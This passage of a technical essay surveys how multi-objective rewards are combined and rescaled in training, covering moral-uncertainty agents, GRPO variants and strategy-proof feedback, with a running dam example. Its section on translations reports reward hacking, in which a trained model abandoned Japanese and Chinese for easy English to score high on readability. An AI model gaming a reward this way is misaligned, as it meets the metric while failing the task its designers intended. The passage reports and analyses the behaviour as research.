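Later researchers have replaced Ecoffet and Lehman's hand-written theories with language models. *AMULED* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026) first trains an agent on an ordinary task and then fine-tunes it with moral feedback. A language model plays five roles (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics) and, in each role, assigns the available actions probabilities that add up to 1. A formula combines the five sets of probabilities into a reward, and a penalty keeps the agent close to its original policy.

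In one task, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. On the way, it can comfort five crying babies and might wake six sleeping ones. Feedback from the model led the robot to comfort 63.1% more crying babies and wake 60.3% fewer sleeping ones, on a path 5.1% longer. In a driving task, the agent rescued 38.4% more people than agents trained on human feedback and had fewer collisions. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that the "human" feedback came from simulated policies that followed ethical rules. No people judged whether the agents' choices were right.

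The earlier version also shows why hand-written rewards are awkward. In the milk task, adding 1 for each crying baby and subtracting 1 for each sleeping one worked better than the language model. But in the driving task, a reward of 400 per rescue and 20 for staying in lane made the agent pursue rescues, with many more collisions and lane changes. GPT-4o-mini, the small language model used for the main results, sometimes recommended going right even though its own answer identified a sleeping baby there and classed disturbing it as wrong.

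Making probabilities add up to 1 puts the five roles on one scale but, like a narrow scheme, leaves them no way to report that one decision matters more than another. The formula for combining the roles is more questionable. Dubey and colleagues took it from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors and gives less weight to a sensor that disagrees with the others. That makes sense for sensors, because an odd reading often means the sensor is broken. But a moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be right, and the formula would reduce its influence anyway. Adding a near-copy of a theory would also make both versions look more credible, so whoever chooses the roles could easily tilt the result.

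In their tests, this formula did better on most measures than majority voting, averaging or taking the highest probability, though not on lane changes. They didn't compare it with variance normalisation or the Borda rule. They also gave the five roles equal weight at the start, so the results don't show how the agent would respond to different credences.

Other work on language models has either combined theories without training an agent or trained a model on one theory at a time. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) maximises expected choice-worthiness over the outputs of models built on different ethical theories. The combination agreed with common-sense morality better than a single model did, but the part of the study that asked PhD students for judgements used at most 16 sentence pairs and no moral dilemmas. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to move a language model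 towards a chosen framework. Within 150 training steps, models trained towards utilitarianism and deontology shifted towards those theories on unfamiliar dilemmas, but training towards virtue ethics produced no improvement. In the deontological model, the alignment scores for utilitarianism and virtue ethics fell to 0.265 and 0.079. Each model has a single target, so this method doesn't require deciding how much one theory's reward should count against another's.

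## How rewards are rescaled in current multi-objective training

A translation model may get one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and a walking robot may get ten or more for speed, balance, energy use and so on. Most training methods need a single number, so engineers usually add the rewards together. If one reward varies by hundreds of units and another by hundredths, the model learns almost entirely from the first.

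### Ways to choose the multipliers

Researchers call combining many rewards into one number *scalarisation*. The simplest version is a sum with fixed weights, $r=\sum_k w_k r_k$. Each weight must both convert units and reflect importance, and engineers tend to find workable values by trial and error.

Min-max scaling is range normalisation in which the agent has to estimate each reward's worst and best values. The engineer applies the weights afterwards, so rescaling and weighting are separate steps.

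Another option is to keep running averages. The best-known example is PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). Game-playing agents at the time usually clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which made a small gain and a large one look alike. PopArt instead tracks the mean $\mu$ and the mean square $\nu$ of the values $y$ that the network is learning to predict:

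$$\mu\leftarrow(1-\beta)\mu+\beta y,\qquad \nu\leftarrow(1-\beta)\nu+\beta y^2,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\nu-\mu^2}.$$

The network learns to predict $(y-\mu)/\sigma$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. PopArt was designed to stabilize learning, not to divide influence fairly among rewards, but if each reward has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, it becomes a variance scheme computed over recent experience.

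Many language models now train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which takes its scale from a handful of answers. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer $j$ gets an *advantage*, which measures how far its total reward $r_j$ is above or below the group's average:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

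### Standardising the sum or each reward

With several rewards, GRPO adds them up before it standardises. The alternative is to standardise each reward within the group first:

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{kj}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for language models. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for image generation, where a picture may have to contain the right text in the right colour and also look good. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a final rescaling over the whole batch of prompts, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

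Suppose a model proposes ways to run the dam, and one group of its answers is plans A, B, C and D. The rewards are the energy and fish values from the original table, with weights of 0.48 and 0.52. The table gives the advantages computed without GDPO's last step.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise the sum | 0.79 | −0.64 | **1.14** | −1.29 |
| Standardise the sum, with energy in units a tenth the size | **1.47** | 0.09 | −1.33 | −0.24 |
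| Standardise each reward first, with either unit | **0.31** | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.37 |

If the engineer standardises the sum, a change of units turns C from the most encouraged plan into the most discouraged one. Standardising each reward before summing gives the same advantages whatever the units. This is variance normalisation over the four plans, so A ranks first, as it did for the operator. The operator had to pick one plan, but training makes both A and C more likely and leaves the choice between them to later updates.

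Ichihara and colleagues prove more generally that, in very large groups with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward before summing makes both about 0.71. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the group's standard deviation, doesn't fix the imbalance, because that division scales every advantage in a group equally and so doesn't affect the balance between rewards.

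*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewards that move in opposite directions can also shrink a shared denominator towards zero, which magnifies noise. At the dam, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 11.4, but it would be 27.4 if energy and fish were uncorrelated. The conflict therefore more than doubles all four advantages and gives this prompt more weight in training.

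Liu and colleagues illustrate a different loss with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. They are the same if the other answer passes both. Standardising each reward first doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41, which reflects the extra success.

Their example with three answers is less convincing. Two answers pass only the first test and one passes only the second, so all three have the same total reward, and GRPO's advantages are zero and provide no training signal. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, contrary to what Liu and colleagues state, because the standardised rewards for the two tests are exact opposites and cancel.

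### Translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, which used models with about three billion parameters, give the clearest evidence that the choice of rescaling method matters. For English to Japanese, one reward measured accuracy and another measured how easy the Japanese was to read. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and then stopped using Japanese at all, and one of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

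This is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a reward without doing what the designer wanted. Standardising each reward first prevented it here, and the final scores were 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, a judge not used in training, preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

For Llama's translations into Chinese, the researchers counted how often the output wasn't in Chinese. They also tried to fix the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in other languages.

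| Share of output not in Chinese | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 14.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% | 5.6% |
| Repaired reward | 14.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

With the repaired reward, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, and preferred MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time. Most of the harm therefore came from a reward that a model could satisfy by writing English. Better scaling limited the damage while the flaw went unnoticed, but added little once it was fixed.

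The results are harder to interpret when the rewards conflict. In a test on following instructions, one reward model tended to favour long answers, while a second reward favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO improved the first score at the expense of the second. MO-GRPO barely changed either (for the Qwen model, the first went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second from 0.42 to 0.44). Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but it could equally be a stalemate, since the test had no independent judge of whether the answers improved.

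Liu and colleagues found more modest gains. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they dropped the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO also beat GRPO in image generation. Training on either of two rewards alone lowered the other, while GDPO improved both.

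### One scale per prompt or one scale for all

Standardising within a group computes a new scale for every prompt, so it discards how much the stakes differ between prompts. If the plans for one month differ by a thousand fish and the plans for another differ by ten, the standardised fish reward has the same spread in both months. With two answers per group, standardising preserves only which answer scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes for GRPO. Standardising each reward separately then amounts to a weighted vote between the two answers.

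Standardising rewards within each prompt removes differences in stakes between prompts, which is sometimes desirable. *PackFlow* (Subramanian, Pan et al., 2026) trains a model to propose crystal structures, with one reward for low energy and one for small forces on the atoms. A crystal's energy grows with the number of atoms in it, so comparing a large crystal with a small one would mostly compare their sizes. *PackFlow* therefore standardises both rewards among candidates for the same crystal before mixing them. Varying the mixing weight shifted performance smoothly from one reward to the other. In this case, the differences between prompts carry no information about what matters. They do matter when some prompts are about dangerous drug interactions and others are about vitamins, because the safety reward ought to count for more in the dangerous cases.

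A fixed scale keeps those differences. Ichihara and colleagues tested one using means and variances they had estimated beforehand from older translation data. Like MO-GRPO, it prevented reward hacking, and it performed only slightly worse. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for each group. They also warn that means and variances differ between kinds of text, so estimates from the wrong kind can make learning unstable.

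Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, use a fixed scale for a medical question-answering model. Before reinforcement learning starts, they sample many answers from the model and record the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward. Every later reward becomes

$$\tilde r_k=\text{clip}\left(\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right),$$

where $\delta$ is a limit such as 5. This is close to broad variance normalisation, with the untrained model's answers as the option measure. It resembles the proposal to use an agent's fundamental prior, except that engineers can actually compute it.

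The balance between rewards then depends on how much the starting model's scores varied on each one. Suppose a reward gives 1 for including a helpful picture and 0 otherwise, and only 3% of the original answers include one. Its standard deviation is 0.17, so including a picture is worth 5.2 units on the new scale, even after clipping at 5. A pass-or-fail reward that half the answers satisfied would be worth only 2. Because the scale is frozen, a picture is still worth 5.2 units after the model has learned to include one in most answers. Clipping also gives an answer 50 standard deviations below average the same score as one 5 below. Both effects follow from the formula, but Xu and colleagues' tests of their weighting methods don't compare the frozen scale with one that updates during training.

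Robotics engineers sometimes avoid equalising rewards. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, compute a separate advantage for each reward but divide them all by the standard deviation of their sum. This keeps the updates at a stable size and preserves the rewards' relative scale, which they argue would be lost if each advantage were standardised separately. That makes sense if the designer chose the rewards' sizes deliberately, for example by making the penalty for jerky movement small.

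Munn and colleagues instead handle conflicts by giving some rewards priority over others. They divide the rewards into task goals, such as reaching a target speed, and *regularisers*, which keep movement smooth or efficient. For each reward, they compute the change to the network that would improve it. If a regulariser's change works against a task's, they remove the conflicting part of the regulariser's change and leave the task's intact. Their method beat standard training by 4.6% on average over 13 simulated robot tasks, with larger gains where rewards conflicted more. Standard training also preserves the ratios between rewards, so the scaling doesn't explain the improvement.

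### Scales that move during training

An agent that discovers the range of each objective as it learns has to keep changing its scale. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents to allocate a simulated city's resources among several objectives. They set each objective's minimum to zero, because none can fall below it, and its maximum to the highest value the agent has reached so far. They acknowledge that each new maximum may make training unstable, though they don't measure the instability, and they say that the agent eventually learns the best behaviour.

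In the dam example, a new record can change which plan wins. Suppose the operator uses this method with a weighted sum and hasn't discovered plan A yet. The highest known energy value is B's 55, so B scores 0.532 and beats C, at 0.52. When the operator discovers A, which yields 100, the energy range nearly doubles and B's score drops to 0.32. C now wins, and energy output falls from 55 to zero. If the power company could steer the search, it would get more energy by keeping the operator from finding A.

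In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues use a smoothed form of *Tchebycheff scalarisation* instead of a weighted sum. This method multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best known value by the objective's weight, then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. At the dam, with ranges of 100, the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.52 for A, 0.468 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.494 for D. The method therefore picks B, which no weighted sum can select. It still needs the best value of every objective, so it doesn't remove the need for a scale.

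A fixed set of recorded data can keep the scale from moving. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot controller on past runs and scales each objective's return so that 1 is the maximum. When the researchers use the controller, they set its target to 1 on every objective. But the recorded runs may not include the best possible ones, as Yang and colleagues note about the high-quality runs they select for further training.

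The scale also moves in group standardisation, because the model's current behaviour determines which answers appear in a group. With all four dam plans in the group, A has the highest advantage. Suppose the model then learns to propose A most of the time, so that a typical group contains A three times and C once. Energy and fish now have the same spread, so the objective with the heavier weight determines which plan scores higher. Each A gets an advantage of about −0.02 and C gets 0.07. Training first favoured A but now pushes the model weakly towards C. Variance voting could switch back and forth for a similar reason in the moral uncertainty experiments, but this calculation doesn't show how often language models do so.

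Group size, the number of answers per group, affects where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* studies a bonus for giving diverse answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changed the predicted final probability of the best answer by up to 0.19, depending on group size. Trained models with nine billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight. Group size usually depends on the computing budget, and it shouldn't affect how much diversity is worth.

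### Small differences and noise

Suppose that in a quiet month the true fish value is 50 for all four dam plans, but the measurements for A, B, C and D are 50.0, 50.1, 50.0 and 50.1. Standardising turns these into −1, 1, −1 and 1. With the usual energy values, the advantages are 0.16 for A, 0.59 for B, −1.20 for C and 0.45 for D. Training now reinforces B and D more than A, because a measurement error of 0.1 fish has outweighed a difference of 55 units of energy.

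*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the update noisier when the model's answers to a prompt vary little in reward. The lower bound on that noise is inversely proportional to the variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. The proof covers only a single reward, but standardising several rewards separately applies the same division to each, so a nearly constant reward can add noise even when the others vary widely.

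Programmers usually add a small constant to the denominator. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* suggests that this steadies a reward that is nearly constant within a group. It does if the reward is exactly constant, or if the added constant is large compared with the noise. PackFlow uses $10^{-8}$, which is too small to help with the fish measurements, whose standard deviation is 0.05. A constant of 5 would work, but choosing it means deciding that differences much smaller than 5 fish don't matter, so the engineer again has to judge the size of differences in each reward's own units.

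Standardising can also suppress noise. In one of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, an agent chose among 50 actions, with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. This shows that standardising helps when the most variable reward is also the noisiest. But apart from noise, the three rewards had the same best action, so the experiment doesn't test how MO-GRPO divides influence between objectives that favour different actions.

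### Easy rewards and unequal weights

Rewards rescaled to equal spread can still have unequal effects on what a model learns, because some are easier to satisfy. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered under GDPO but began to decline again under GRPO after about 400 steps. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the model got 29.8% right before this training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. It also gave far fewer overlong answers after GDPO than before training.

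Halving an objective's weight need not halve its influence on the final model. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length for a larger model from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed. It rose clearly only at 0.25. A weight determines how much a reward counts when two answers differ on it, but if the model can easily satisfy the reward on almost every prompt, even a small weight is enough for it to learn to do so.

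Their remedy was to give the length reward only to correct answers. This raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also made the effect of lowering the length weight more predictable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, makes a similar recommendation. It reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a simpler baseline, and attributes this partly to lesser rewards diluting the signal from correctness. This is weak evidence against GDPO, since one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

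Making one reward conditional on another works when one objective clearly has priority, as correctness does over brevity. At the dam, neither energy nor fish has clear priority, and a rule that rewarded the fish objective only when energy output was high enough would give priority to energy.

Xu and colleagues tested a more ambitious form of equality. After putting their medical rewards on the frozen scale, they adjusted the weights during training so that each reward would supply the same share of the total. If $\bar r_k$ is a reward's average over the latest batch and $\lambda_k$ its weight, the share is

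$$\frac{\lambda_k\bar r_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j\bar r_j}.$$

The weights and scores oscillated, and between steps 200 and 400 the model largely stopped calling up images. Xu and colleagues say this happened because the rule cut the weight of whatever the model had just learned and raised the weight of skills it wasn't ready to learn, so the model kept forgetting and relearning. A more basic flaw in the rule is that adding a constant to a reward changes its average, and so its weight, even though it changes no comparison between answers.

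The replacement method raises a reward's weight when the model scores below a target or does badly on safety, and lowers it when the reward is correlated with others. In a comparison on 100 difficult cases, doctors preferred the new method's answers in 32 and the old method's in 15. They found 9 severe errors in the new method's answers and 21 in the old method's.

Without a correction for correlation, an operator who enters the same fish reward twice under different names and standardises each copy gives fish twice the influence. Xu and colleagues divide each reward's weight by 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with the others, which halves the weight of each copy. But because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation, it also reduces the weights of rewards that conflict. The correlation between energy and fish at the dam is −0.85, so both would lose almost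 half their weight relative to any third reward uncorrelated with either. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead corrects for correlation in GDPO by multiplying all the advantages in a batch by a common factor, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between rewards.

### Strategic reports

Ichihara and colleagues found reward hacking in which the model being trained exploited a fixed readability score. Nobody changed the score to give readability more influence. The rewards in Liu and colleagues' experiments also came from fixed tests, which nobody changed to give an objective more influence. Xu and colleagues used ratings from real users, and found that 96% of a sample of likes seemed reasonable but only 76% of dislikes. They treat the rest as noise to filter out rather than as attempts to steer the model. None of these experiments therefore tests whether a scaling method resists strategic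 reports. The closest to such a test is Shabadi and Mallik's auction, in which policies learned to overbid when bids were free.

A representative could exploit these formulas by misreporting its scores. If the engineer adds up raw rewards, the fisheries agency can gain by multiplying its scores by ten. Standardising each reward first prevents this, but the agency can still gain by reporting 0, 40, 100 and 40 for the four plans, as in the earlier example. A's advantage then falls from 0.31 to 0.02 and C's from 0.22 to 0.13, so C takes the lead. Under Xu and colleagues' adaptive weights, a reward gains weight when the model scores below that reward's target. Once the scale is frozen, a representative could therefore lower all its scores and claim that its objective was being neglected.

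In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues study training in which several people label a model's outputs and each may misreport to pull the model towards their own preferences. The researchers prove that existing methods aren't strategy-proof and that a single strategic labeller can do arbitrarily large harm to the group's total welfare. They also prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategy-proof method must do $k$ times worse than the best policy in the worst case. Random dictatorship already guarantees $1/k$ of the highest possible total welfare if nobody's utility is negative, so other strategy-proof methods can do little better in the worst case.

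Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on the median of the labellers' estimated rewards, since one extreme report can't move a median very far. The method is approximately strategy-proof if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and samples grow. It suits a company with hundreds of labellers but offers little to the dam operator, who has two reports, because the weighted median of two numbers is the one with more weight.
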